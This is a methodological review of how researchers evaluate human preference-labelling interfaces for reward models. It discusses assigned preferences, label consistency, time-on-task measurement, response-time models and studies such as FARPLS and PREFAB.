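To check labellers' self-reports, a researcher has to know what the labellers want. One solution is to assign them a preference. The researcher writes a reward function, describes it in words, asks participants to answer as if it were their own, and then compares their answers with the function.

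*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* used a formula that scored job offers on salary, days of home working and length of probation. The study turned the formula into a description of an imaginary person and collected 50 responses from crowd workers, who answered on that person's behalf. Participants spent one minute each on comparisons, ranking and clustering, in random order. After every answer, an algorithm updated its estimate of the formula and picked another job to show.

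Most participants felt that the algorithm understood their preferences and suggested better jobs over time, and they felt this most often with comparisons. Yet the jobs they ended up with were about equally good for all three query types, as measured by the formula. The researchers report no statistical test of this result, so they may have missed a small difference, but there is no sign that the algorithm learned people's preferences better from comparisons.

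Speed may explain the feeling. At the rates above, a comparison took about 4 seconds and a ranking or clustering query took between 6 and 7.5 (author's own arithmetic). Each query introduced one new job, so people making comparisons saw more jobs in their minute. The question also combined two things, since a participant could notice that the jobs were improving without knowing what the algorithm had learned.

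In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) split the self-report into parts. They asked 21 crowd workers to choose magazine covers from AI-generated pictures that were either realistic or vividly coloured, but seldom both. Each task description implied a target, such as a realistic picture with muted colours for a history journal, or the reverse for a teenagers' science magazine.

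Participants gave feedback in four ways. They picked the better of two pictures, ranked all the pictures, ranked only their top three, and set bounds. To set bounds, they moved sliders to mark the least realism and vividness they would accept (the hard bounds) and the levels they would like (the soft bounds). The system sometimes added a picture from just outside the hard bounds so that participants could check whether they were missing something better. Afterwards, participants rated three statements about each method from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings.

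| Method | "takes a lot of mental effort to use" | "allows me to fully express my preferences" | "I trust that my results … are optimal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft and hard bounds | 3.75 | 4.25 | 4.50 |
| Ranking the top three | 3.00 | 3.58 | 4.00 |
| Pairwise comparison | 2.75 | 3.20 | 3.83 |
| Full ranking | 2.25 | 2.58 | 3.50 |

The second statement is about the form of the query. The third is about the outcome, which participants had some basis for judging because they had watched the pictures change in response to their feedback. They trusted bounds significantly more than each of the other methods. They also rated bounds as more expressive, but the difference from top-three ranking fell just short of significance (adjusted p = .06). Chen and colleagues, however, describe this difference as significant.

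The four methods rank in the same order in every column, perhaps because expressing more takes more work. But participants may also have assumed that a method with so many controls must be expressive and trustworthy, and averages like these can't rule that out.

The assigned targets allow a partial check of whether people were right to trust bounds. Chen and colleagues compared the best picture each person had seen after two rounds of feedback with the best one available. Bounds did better than comparisons and full ranking, though only just significantly (adjusted p = .05 for both), and did not differ significantly from top-three ranking. People's trust in bounds therefore had some justification, unlike the feeling of being understood in the job study.

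Chen and colleagues also tried to infer confidence from behaviour. They reasoned that confident people stop soon after a good picture appears, while doubtful people keep searching. Their measure amounts to the round in which the first good picture appeared divided by the total number of rounds, so someone who sees a good picture in round 4 and stops after round 5 scores 0.8. This can favour slower methods. A method that takes nine rounds to find a good picture scores 0.9 if the person stops after the tenth, while a method that finds one in the first round scores only 0.5 if the person stops after the second (author's own arithmetic). Another problem, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that people may stop because they are tired.

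The main limitation of assigned preferences is that participants skip the first of the three judgements, working out what they want, because the researcher has told them. In the cover task, they could also read a realism score and a vividness score below each picture, so they might have chosen just by matching these numbers to the description. A participant can also misread the description, in which case the learner may model that reading perfectly and still get a poor score.

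Accuracy is harder to judge when people use their own preferences. The job study's researchers also had two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam search 75 possible traffic-control settings according to their own priorities. Each expert used both comparisons and ranking, and stopped when satisfied. Ranking led both experts to the same setting, but comparisons led them to two different ones, so at least one expert must have been satisfied with two different settings. Without an answer key, nobody can tell whether those two settings were equally good or one was a mistake.

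### Asking the same question again

A researcher can measure label consistency without an answer key by repeating some queries. This works best when the two options swap positions and enough time has passed that the labeller can't remember the first answer. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend rewording the question to find labels that depend on the wording.

They analysed two existing datasets and found that removing the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This shows that the choice of labellers affects the results, but not that the remaining labels were more accurate.

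It also takes many repetitions to learn much about one person. Suppose a labeller has a mild preference and picks A 75% of the time. If the two answers are independent, the chance of the same answer twice is

0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

A labeller who guesses at random repeats an answer 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling these two labellers apart at the usual 5% significance threshold, a researcher needs about 120 repeated pairs (author's own arithmetic). That is four times as many queries as each of Peng and colleagues' participants answered in total. In a small study, repeating pairs can therefore identify careless groups of labellers more easily than careless individuals.

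A labeller can also be consistent and still fail to communicate. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of people who read "helpful" differently, one taking it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both will repeat their answers, but a researcher who combines their labels will be mixing judgements of two different qualities. Conversely, a labeller who realises halfway through that smell matters more to them than colour will look inconsistent, despite having learned something true about their own taste. And the labeller whose favourite-smelling mushrooms were always heavy would answer repeated questions the same way each time, while the reward model learned to favour weight instead of smell.

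### Letting people judge what the system learned

The most complete check is to train a system on each set of answers and let the labeller choose between the results. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) did this in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, with ten students and a simulated car. Each student answered 20 ordinary comparisons between two ways of driving and 20 "rich" comparisons, in which they also named the feature most responsible for their choice, such as speed or distance to other cars. They could skip a question if unsure.

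Basu and colleagues used these answers to learn two reward functions per student. They then used each function to drive the car in ten new traffic situations, and the student chose between the two drives in each. Students chose the drive based on rich queries 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher on all four statements, including "Trajectory X matches what I want the car to do" (p < .001).

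This is better evidence than asking the students whether they had communicated well, because they were judging behaviour they could see. But the comparison was not quite even. Each rich query asked for two answers, so the rich method had up to 40 answers to learn from and the ordinary method had 20. The result shows that the car learned more per query from rich queries, but not that it learned more per minute. Basu and colleagues also don't say whether students knew which method produced each drive. If they did, some may have favoured the drive from the method that had taken them more effort. Hiding the source, as Bıyık and colleagues did, would prevent this.

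A smaller pilot came close to testing whether people's beliefs about their accuracy were correct. Participants strongly agreed that answering feature questions had improved their ability to compare drives (6.0 out of 7 on average). Basu and colleagues also estimated how reliably people picked the drive that scored higher on their own estimated reward function. For two drives that differed by 0.5 in score, the estimates imply that people would pick the better one 69% of the time with ordinary comparisons and 94% of the time with rich queries (author's own arithmetic). People were therefore apparently right that they had become more accurate. But the algorithm for rich queries chose pairs that differed in only a few features, and Basu and colleagues suggest that these pairs may have been easier to compare. If so, the feature question itself may have contributed little.

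Wu's results suggest that the usual measure of a reward model, how often it picks the better of two outputs, is not strict enough to replace human judges. When Wu flipped 10% of the training labels at random, the model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. In the smaller of the two models tested, flipping about one label in six was enough to halve the average gap between the scores of better and worse responses. A labeller whose answers were often wrong could therefore have trained a model that still had high accuracy.

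A blind choice between learned behaviours has limits too. It shows only which behaviour is better, and a person may dislike both, so there is good reason to collect separate ratings, as Basu and colleagues did. It also tests the whole system at once, so if one interface comes with a better way of selecting pairs, the interface may get credit for gains that came from the selection.

Answering queries can also change what people want. Someone who has just answered 20 questions about which feature mattered may pay more attention to lane position, and so prefer the car that learned to give it more weight. Wu cites experiments in which experimenters secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, and those people later shifted their voting intentions. When the preference is the labeller's own, a researcher can't fully tell whether the system learned an existing preference or the interface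 helped to create it. Asking labellers to choose again a few weeks later would at least show whether the preference had lasted.

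## Time on task: how it is recorded and what it contains

To measure time on task, the researcher has to decide when the clock starts and stops, what to do about breaks and which average to report. These decisions can change the result as much as the interface does, even though time on task looks like the most objective of the usual measures because it doesn't depend on labellers' memory or on how they interpret a question.

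### When the clock starts and stops

Suppose Dora compares 30 pairs of chatbot answers and types a short reason for each choice. She spends four minutes on the instructions, two on practice queries and, at the end, three on a questionnaire. Each pair takes 2 seconds to load, then she takes 12 seconds to read it, 4 to decide and 6 to type her reason. Partway through, she leaves for five minutes. Four reasonable timing rules give very different results for this session (author's own arithmetic).

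| Timing rule | Total | Per label |
|---|---|---|
| From opening the study to submitting the questionnaire | 26 minutes | 52 seconds |
| From the first real query to the last answer | 17 minutes | 34 seconds |
| The same, without the tea break | 12 minutes | 24 seconds |
| From each pair appearing on screen to the click on an answer | 8 minutes | 16 seconds |

The first rule measures how much of Dora's day the study takes up. The third is closer to the time someone who already knows the job spends on a label. The last works well for comparing easy and hard pairs on one interface, but it makes comparisons between interfaces unfair. Dora types her reasons after clicking, so this rule doesn't count that time, and an interface that asks for reasons would look as fast as one that doesn't. Leaving out instructions and practice also favours whichever interface needs more explaining.

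Professional testers also differ in how they measure time. *Rent a Car in Just 0, 60, 240 or 1,217 Seconds?* describes an exercise with fifteen teams, in which those that used similar approaches often reached similar results. The article recommends defining the procedure precisely, reporting success rates along with times, and leaving failed attempts out of the average time. But if slow people are the most likely to give up, leaving out failed attempts removes more slow times from the harder interface and makes it look faster than it is.

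When the options are long, reading can take up so much of the recorded time that the form of the query hardly affects it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), labellers took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a difficult question, and 455 seconds, only 9% more, to complete a fuller procedure in which they also marked passages in both answers. The researchers suggest that the marking added little time because choosing already required careful reading. They also calculate that the fuller procedure was over nine times faster per training pair, because it produced 10.4 pairs on average instead of one. Most of those pairs are synthetic, however, so the time saved depends on whether a reward model learns as much from them as from real ones.

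In *About Time*, Rummel uses a graph to separate the fixed part of a recorded time from the part that varies. The graph plots the percentage of participants still working, on a logarithmic scale, against the time elapsed. If the same proportion of the remaining participants finishes each second, the points form a straight line. In one example the line starts at about 3 seconds, which is roughly the time everyone needs for the screen to respond and for the mouse to reach the button. Rummel calls this "click time". The slope gives the "think time", and a flatter line means that people think for longer. A researcher could use the graph to check whether a new interface is slow because its questions are hard or because its buttons are awkward.

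### Why a few slow answers dominate the average

Task times are skewed to the right, with most bunched at the low end and a long tail of slow ones. Sauro, in *Graph and Calculator for Confidence Intervals for Task Times*, explains that this happens because nobody can finish faster than some minimum, while a few people take exceptionally long.

Suppose ten people answer the same comparison in 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 19, 25 and 156 seconds. The last person worked for 36 seconds and spent the other two minutes on the phone. The table shows three averages of these times. The geometric mean is the average of the logarithms of the times, converted back into seconds. All arithmetic in this example is the author's own.

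| Treatment of the phone call | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in | 28.0 | 13.0 | 16.6 |
| Subtracted | 16.0 | 13.0 | 14.3 |
| Whole answer deleted | 13.8 | 12.0 | 12.9 |

The phone call adds 75% to the mean and 16% to the geometric mean, but does not change the median. Deleting the whole answer makes all three averages too low, because it also removes the slowest person's 36 seconds of real work.

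Researchers usually can't subtract a break because they don't know it happened, so they rely on cut-offs. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, dropped times more than three standard deviations from the mean, and applied this to batches of 50 answers. The same rule would not exclude the phone call from the ten times above, because the call inflates the standard deviation so much that 156 seconds is only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. In a sample of ten, no value can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean.

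*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* used a stricter cut-off, dropping any time further from the median than one and a half times the range that contains the middle half of the times. In the example, the limit would be 26.5 seconds, so the rule would remove the time that included the phone call. But it would also have removed the slowest person's answer if the phone had never rung. Both rules have lower limits below zero here, so neither would remove a fast answer. On skewed times, such rules therefore tend to make labelling look quicker.

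Some very slow times are normal. Rummel notes that if a constant fraction of the people still working finishes each minute, about 6% of people will take at least four times the median time.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about which average to report. Sauro and Lewis (2010), in *Average Task Times in Usability Tests*, ran simulations with data from 61 large usability tasks. In small samples the median is a biased estimate of the population median, and they found that the geometric mean had 13% less error and 22% less bias than the sample median. Cordes had earlier recommended the ordinary mean in *The effects of running fewer subjects on time‐on‐task measures* (1993), also based on simulations.

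The two recommendations have different aims. Cordes examined how well each sample average estimates the same average in the population, while Sauro and Lewis looked for the best estimate of a typical time. The geometric mean better describes the time a typical answer takes. Planning requires the ordinary mean, because only the ordinary mean multiplied by the number of answers gives the total time. Multiplying the geometric mean of 14.3 seconds by ten answers gives 143 seconds, but the ten people worked for a total of 160 seconds.

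### From logarithms to a ratio

Suppose ten other people see the same pair on an interface that also asks which feature mattered most. They take 10, 12, 15, 17, 18, 20, 25, 29, 37 and 60 seconds, with a mean of 24.3. If the phone call stays in the first group's data, plain comparisons average 28.0 seconds and appear slower than comparisons with the added question.

A comparison of logarithms is less sensitive to a single extreme time. Without the phone call, the logarithms average 2.66 in the first group and 3.05 in the second, a difference of 0.39. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing the original numbers, so this difference means the richer query typically takes about 1.5 times as long. With the phone call included, the ratio would be 1.3, which is too low but still shows that the richer query takes longer.

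The 95% confidence interval for the difference in logarithms runs from −0.09 to 0.87, or from 0.9 to 2.4 as a ratio, where 1 means no difference. The richer query could therefore be slightly faster or take more than twice as long.

In *The use of transformation when comparing two means*, Bland (1996) explains why researchers should choose logarithms over other ways of transforming skewed data. Bland compared skinfold measurements from patients with two bowel diseases, using square roots, logarithms and reciprocals. Converting the reciprocal results back gave an absurd upper limit of 45.5 millimetres for the difference. Only logarithms gave a sensible interval after conversion, a ratio between 0.89 and 2.03.

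Sometimes a researcher needs seconds instead of a ratio. Transparent Statistics' *Effect size appendix* shows how to recover the ordinary mean if the logarithms follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

mean time = exp(μ + σ²/2)

For the two groups above, the formula gives 16.0 and 24.4 seconds, almost exactly the means of the raw times. It also shows why the ordinary mean is further above the geometric mean, exp(μ), when people's times vary more.

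### Practice and fatigue

People get faster with practice, so a short study measures only the slow beginning. The usual pattern is a power law, in which each doubling of experience cuts the time by the same percentage. If the first query takes T seconds, query number n takes

T × n^(−b)

where a larger b means faster learning. Suppose a plain comparison takes 30 seconds at first and gets 10% faster with each doubling, while a feature query starts at 45 seconds but gets 15% faster. The table shows the average time per query (author's own arithmetic).

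| Length of the job | Comparison | Feature query |
|---|---|---|
| 30 queries | 20.7 seconds | 25.6 seconds |
| 3,000 queries | 10.5 seconds | 9.0 seconds |

A study with 30 queries would correctly find that comparisons are faster for beginners, but someone collecting a large dataset would save time with feature queries. Although the numbers are invented, the problem is realistic, since people usually have more to learn with a new interface than with a choice between two options. Plotting time against query number would at least show whether participants were still getting faster when the study ended.

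Hata and colleagues provide the best evidence on much longer periods. They analysed about nine million annotations by crowd workers who described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other workers' questions and answers. The time per check fell from 4.5 seconds when workers started the task to under 3.4 by the time they stopped, and the improvement followed a power law. Hata and colleagues recorded no times for the other two tasks.

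Accuracy changed little as workers got faster. Among those who completed at least 100 batches, it went from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checks. Hata and colleagues counted an answer as correct if most other workers agreed with it. The researchers' own judgement matched the majority in 98.2% of a sample of 1,000.

This finding is reassuring about fatigue only for people who can stop when they like. Only 177 of the 3,913 checkers completed 100 batches, and the accuracy figures exclude those who got tired or bored early. Hata and colleagues contrast crowd workers with US Air Force personnel, whose performance declined during long mandatory shifts. A contractor who labels for eight hours a day may be more like the Air Force personnel. The checkers also judged whether a question fit an image, which has a mostly clear answer, so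 the finding may not extend to close preferences.

Workers also became more formulaic with experience. In the question-writing task, the share of distinct word pairs fell from 60.7% to 54.0%, and about 7% of the people who described images eventually reused generic sentences that fitted almost any picture. This could be a problem for interfaces that ask for written reasons. The method of Peng and colleagues treats every feature a labeller doesn't mention as irrelevant, so a stock phrase would generate wrong labels even if the choice was right.

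### What a slow or fast answer means

Time on task alone doesn't show why a labeller was slow or fast. A labeller may be slow because the options are nearly equal, because they are reading carefully or because they are looking at something else. A fast answer can mean that the choice was obvious or that the labeller didn't read the options.

Recording where labellers look helps show what they spend their time on. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) adds labellers' reading behaviour to their preference judgements. In one example, the prompt asked for ways to flavour beef patties, and attention concentrated on an odd phrase about mayonnaise as a weapon. Time spent on that phrase is weak evidence of how close the choice was.

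Rummel describes a similar case from a study in which people searched a screen for a piece of information. The slower times fell into groups about 1.5 seconds apart. Eye tracking showed that people who missed the target scanned the whole screen again, and each extra scan added about the same amount of time. The better of the two designs made people less likely to miss the target on the first scan, but it didn't make scanning faster.

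Despite these ambiguities, some researchers use response times to estimate how strongly a person prefers one option. Their starting point is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. It assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence for A or B, and chooses as soon as the evidence reaches a boundary on either side. A strong preference pushes the evidence quickly in one direction. If u is the difference between the scores of the two options and a is the distance to each boundary, then

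P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au))

average decision time = (a/u) × tanh(au), or a² if u = 0

where tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the score difference multiplied by 2a. The second adds information that choices alone can't provide, as the following values for a = 1 show (author's own arithmetic, in arbitrary units of time).

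| Score difference, u | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

In the last two rows, the labeller picks A almost every time, so it would take many choices to tell the two preferences apart. The decision times, however, differ by a factor of two. Decision time adds much less information when preferences are weak.

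Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, estimate u/a by coding a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, then dividing the average choice by the average decision time. They tested the method on three existing datasets of choices and response times, fitting the model to each participant and then simulating new answers. A system that used both choices and times identified the participant's favourite option more reliably than one that used choices alone.

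The simulated people behaved exactly as the model assumes, so this result shows only that response times would help if real labellers behaved the same way. The model also assumes that a given person needs the same amount of time to take in every query, which is reasonable for pictures of snacks but not for chatbot answers of different lengths. Li and colleagues warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where people's attention varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out bad data.

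Response times also depend on the boundary a, which measures caution. Someone with u = 0.5 and a = 2 takes 3.3 times as long as someone with the same preference and a = 1, and chooses A 88% of the time instead of 73% (author's own arithmetic). A researcher who compared their raw times would wrongly conclude that the cautious person had the weaker preference.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only when they come from the same labeller and involve texts of similar length, and it uses only the order of those times. With simulated response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as the usual Bradley–Terry training to reach the same performance.

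Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons by 227 crowd workers, and tested them on a separate benchmark. Ordinary training scored 52.6%. Adding real response times lowered this to 47.2%, about the same as the 47.7% from ranking the comparisons at random. Agreement between labellers was a much better sign of a strong preference and raised the score to 55.6%. The researchers suspect the problem was how time was recorded, because the totals also included extra ratings and written justifications. Stopping the clock at the choice might have worked better, but the time up to that point can't be recovered from the totals.

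Newer theoretical results are more promising. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model that learns from a few examples can't adapt to every new person from choices alone, but can if it also gets response times. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) applies the drift-diffusion model to labellers whose preferences differ. Both papers assume that decision times follow the drift-diffusion model, an assumption the MultiPref result calls into question.

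For a study of burden, the more useful lesson from these models may be that speed depends on which pairs the researcher selects. Close pairs make choices more informative, but people take longer over them, as Li and colleagues point out. An interface that comes with a method for finding close pairs could therefore look slow even if it is easy to use.

### When labellers have a reason to watch the clock

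Recorded times also change when someone's pay or place in a study depends on them. Online studies often exclude people who answer faster than some minimum. Rummel points out that a high minimum excludes honest participants and a low one misses cheats, and prefers to look for people who don't fit the overall pattern. In one study, five participants were far too fast to fit the pattern of the others, and all five turned out to have cheated. A careless labeller who knows about a fixed minimum can also click at random, wait, and pass as a careful one.

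A maximum distorts the times differently, by removing the slowest answers. If the two groups of ten in the earlier example had been cut off after 20 seconds, two answers would be missing for comparisons and four for the richer query. The means of the remaining times would be 12.4 and 15.3 seconds, so the gap between the interfaces would shrink from 8.3 seconds to 3.0 (author's own arithmetic). Cordes also warns that missing data make the mean too low. To keep workers from feeling rushed, Hata and colleagues allowed an hour for a batch of checks that took about three minutes, which also avoided this problem.

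In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) set a pace far too fast for careful work. Workers watched a stream of images, each visible for a tenth of a second, and pressed a key whenever they saw a target such as a dog. They usually pressed it several images too late, and they missed some targets. The researchers showed the same images to several workers in different random orders and modelled their delays to estimate which images they had meant.

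Five workers who each saw an image for a tenth of a second took half a second per image in total. Workers going at their own pace took 1.7 seconds each, so a majority vote of three took 5.1 seconds. Both methods reached 97% precision, meaning that 97% of the images labelled as dogs showed dogs. The half second includes only the time images were on screen, not the instructions, the countdown or the qualifying test. These add little time per image if each person labels thousands of images, but a lot if each person labels only fifty.

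Krishna and colleagues found no measurable increase in mental workload, perhaps because they told workers in advance that mistakes were fine. The technique suits yes/no questions that people can answer at a glance, but wouldn't work for comparing two long chatbot answers. Because the researcher sets how long everyone takes, time also can't be used to measure difficulty, and harder questions lead to more errors instead of longer times.

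Labellers paid per task earn more per hour as practice makes them faster. Hata and colleagues set prices so that workers could earn $6 an hour, which implies about 30 cents for a three-minute batch of 50 checks. At that price, a beginner taking 4.5 seconds per check would earn $4.80 an hour, rising to $6.35 at the later speed of 3.4 seconds. If a beginner also spent two unpaid minutes reading instructions, the first batch would pay $3.13 an hour (author's own arithmetic).

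Labellers paid per item have a reason to hurry, but they can also slow down to avoid losing the payment. Krishna and colleagues argue that crowd workers examine even simple items slowly and carefully because platforms punish errors. Labellers paid by the hour gain nothing by rushing and may have a reason to take longer. Two studies of the same interface can therefore record different times only because they pay labellers differently.

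Strict rules may also change who labels more than how they label. Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 workers to jobs that required either 96% or 70% accuracy on test questions, and showed only some of them their score. The requirement had no significant effect on accuracy. But of the 267 workers who faced the strict requirement and could see their score, 200 quit once they fell below it. If labellers respond to speed limits in the same way, a strict timer would reduce the average time mostly by causing slow labellers to quit.

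Another 497 people accepted the job in that experiment but left before completing a single batch. They were 30% of everyone who accepted (author's own arithmetic). Any time they spent on the instructions was presumably unpaid, and it wouldn't be included in an average time per completed answer.

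## When effort ratings, time and accuracy disagree

Researchers who record ratings, times and answers in the same session often find that different interfaces do best on different measures. One interface may slow people down but improve their labels, and another may take longer but feel easier. Before deciding which result matters more, researchers have to check that each difference is real and find out what people did with the extra time or effort.

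### A slower interface with steadier answers

Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) compared two interfaces for judging videos of a simulated robot arm that picks up a can and puts it in a bin. They first watched twelve people use a conventional interface with two videos side by side. Many missed details or weren't sure what to look for, and one called the work "incredibly tedious". The researchers then built FARPLS, which adds buttons that jump to key moments such as collisions, and charts that show how unusual a movement is. FARPLS starts with pairs that differ clearly and occasionally repeats a pair. It displays praise if the person gives the same answer again, and a suggestion to take a break if they don't.

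In the main study, 21 people used the conventional interface and another 21 used FARPLS. Everyone labelled 105 different pairs and 10 repeated ones. The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Measure | Conventional | FARPLS | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total labelling time | 1,350 s (448) | 1,877 s (628) | .0017 (one-sided) |
| Consistency on repeated pairs | 0.79 (0.15) | 0.89 (0.16) | .0046 (one-sided) |
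| Mental challenge, 1–7 | 3.28 (1.42) | 3.00 (1.64) | .44 |
| Confidence in own labels, 1–7 | 4.81 (1.40) | 5.29 (1.16) | .20 |

The first p-value comes from a t-test that allows for unequal spread, and the others come from Mann–Whitney tests. A one-sided test checks for a difference in one direction only, which halves the p-value, but the differences in time and consistency would be significant in a two-sided test too.

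People took 11.7 seconds per pair with the conventional interface and 16.3 seconds with FARPLS, or 39% longer. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.6 to 7.6 seconds (author's own calculation). Lyu and colleagues expected FARPLS to take longer because it gives people more to look at. Time per pair fell more steeply during the session with FARPLS, so the gap might shrink in a longer job.

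Whether the extra seconds were worthwhile depends on how much the labels improved. If labellers have a favourite in every pair and contradict themselves only by clicking the wrong option, the earlier formula for repeated answers implies that 12% of answers are mistakes with the conventional interface (consistency 0.79) and 6% with FARPLS (0.89). Each comparison then provides 0.47 bits of information with the conventional interface and 0.68 with FARPLS, instead of 1 bit, which works out to about 2.4 and 2.5 bits a minute (author's own arithmetic). The calculation is rough, because real mistakes are more common on close pairs, but it suggests that FARPLS improved each label without providing much more information per minute.

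Some of the gain in consistency may not reflect better judgement. After every repeated pair, FARPLS showed people whether their answers had been consistent, while the conventional interface didn't. This feedback may have made people more careful, as intended, but it also revealed that the system was checking whether their answers matched, which gave them a reason to try to remember what they had chosen. The two interfaces also used different rules to pick each person's pairs, so one group may have had easier pairs.

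The charts could also raise consistency by highlighting a number that people always follow, even if they would not otherwise have cared about it. In the conventional group, 18 of the 21 people had not considered the robot's power usage and 14 had not considered its contact force. Neither is visible in the videos, but FARPLS could display both. Lyu and colleagues had too few labels to train and test a reward model, so they couldn't check whether the greater consistency would have helped a robot learn more.

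### Did FARPLS leave mental load unchanged?

Participants rated how mentally challenging they found the comparisons in general. The average ratings did not differ significantly, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that the additional features "do not affect the participants' cognitive load". In the abstract, they write more cautiously that FARPLS did not raise the load significantly.

FARPLS scored 0.28 points lower. The standard error of this difference is

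√(1.42²/21 + 1.64²/21) = 0.47

and the 95% interval runs from 1.24 points lower to 0.68 points higher (author's own arithmetic, treating the ratings as measurements). FARPLS could thus have made the comparisons more than a point easier or more than half a point harder. The study is decent evidence against an increase of a full point. It doesn't show that the features had no effect.

The question also does not measure how long the load lasted. People spent about 31 minutes labelling with FARPLS and 23 with the conventional interface. If a rating of 1 means no load and all steps on the scale are equal, multiplying load by time gives a total about 22% higher for FARPLS (author's own arithmetic). That figure is rough because the steps are probably not equal.

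The evidence that FARPLS made the work less boring is weaker than it looks. Boredom averaged 4.95 out of 7 with the conventional interface and 4.19 with FARPLS (one-sided p = .042). Lyu and colleagues say they used one-sided tests only after a two-sided test had found a significant difference. Doubling the p-value gives .08, so this difference shouldn't have passed the two-sided test.

Lyu and colleagues also suggest that labellers were overconfident, because those using the conventional interface were less consistent than FARPLS users but not significantly less confident. They mention the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least able people overestimate themselves most. But the 95% interval for the difference in confidence runs from 0.3 points in favour of the conventional interface to 1.3 in favour of FARPLS (author's own arithmetic), so FARPLS users may well have been more confident.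 It also isn't obvious that a confidence rating of 4.81 out of 7 is too high for someone who repeats about eight answers in ten. To test for overconfidence, a researcher would need to ask each person how many of their repeated answers they expected to match, and compare that with the number that did.

### Less effort in more time

In *PREFAB*, Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026) found a different mismatch when people labelled their own emotions. Their 25 participants each tried three ways of labelling, playing a new round of a two-minute shooting game before each one. After each round, they watched a recording and traced how their arousal, meaning how excited or tense they had felt, rose and fell. In full annotation, they traced the whole recording. PREFAB uses a model trained on other players' data to predict when arousal changed. Participants labelled only short clips around those moments,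 and PREFAB filled the gaps with straight lines. In the third version, they watched each of these clips once before labelling it on a second viewing.

On five-point scales, participants reported significantly less mental and physical load with previews than with full annotation. They were also significantly more confident in their labels. Sixteen of the 25 participants chose the version with previews as the best. The version without previews needed the least viewing time but offered little benefit, and 12 participants chose it as the worst. Many said they had to react immediately to very short clips, which made them tense.

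Moon and colleagues calculated viewing times from the lengths of the clips, which covered 68% of the recording on average. Watching every clip twice brings this to 136%, or about 166 seconds, compared with 122 for full annotation (this report's calculation). They say total time "sometimes reached up to 136%", but that figure is twice the average coverage, so it describes a typical session rather than an extreme one. With previews, annotating the clips takes less time than full annotation only when they cover less than half of the recording, which happened in 3 of the 50 PREFAB sessions.

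Only one participant complained that the previews took too much time for the benefit. The others may have found the first viewing restful because they could watch without responding. During full annotation they had to respond continuously, and some said they had no time to organise their thoughts. But the previews added only about 44 seconds to a two-minute task, which is easy to overlook. At the same rate, an hour of labelling would become about 82 minutes (author's arithmetic), and people might judge the trade-off differently.

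It is also unclear whether the extra confidence came with better labels. Participants later judged the finished curves without knowing which method had produced them, and rated those from previews about as accurate as those from full annotation. Moon and colleagues also measured how well PREFAB could reconstruct a full curve from its most important parts, and found a rank correlation of 0.69. But they took those parts from fully annotated curves, so this tests whether straight lines can fill the gaps, not whether people label a clip more accurately after a preview.

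### Finding out how much time a task needs

FARPLS users chose how long to spend on each pair, so their times don't show how long they needed. They may have needed all 16 seconds, or they may have looked at the charts only because the charts were there. People using the conventional interface might have been just as consistent if they had also taken 16 seconds.

*Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves* (Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein, 2015) describes a five-step method for separating the time people need from the time they choose to spend.

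1. Workers answer questions with known correct answers under different time limits, such as 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 16 seconds. The limits come in random order, and the answer box locks when time runs out.
2. The researcher counts the wrong or missing answers at each limit. In an illustration by Cheng and colleagues, all 20 answers are wrong after one second, 18 after two seconds and none after eight.
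3. The researcher rescales the error rates to run from 0 to 1. This is necessary because someone who guesses on a yes/no question will be wrong only half the time.
4. The researcher fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that here falls from 1 to 0 as people get more time.
5. The area under the curve is the error-time area, or ETA, measured in seconds. The researcher also reads off the time at which the curve drops to 10%.

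One common sigmoid is the logistic curve. If t is the time limit, m is the limit at which the rescaled error rate is one half, and s sets how gradually the curve falls, then

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp((t − m)/s))

The area is very close to m unless the curve is unusually gradual. The curve reaches 10% at m + 2.2s. If extra time never makes an answer worse, the area is the average time people need to get the answer right.

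In one of the tasks, workers had to find a spelling error in a sentence. The area under the error curve was 3.9 seconds and the curve reached 10% at 5.5 seconds, which would fit a logistic curve with m = 3.9 and s = 0.73 (author's own arithmetic). Without a time limit, workers took 10.9 seconds, about twice as long as seemed necessary, although they estimated only 8. They still got 13% of the answers wrong, so the 10% presumably refers to the rescaled error rate. If so, a worker who stops after 5.5 seconds may do nearly as well as they would with unlimited time, but wouldn't necessarily get 90% of the answers right.

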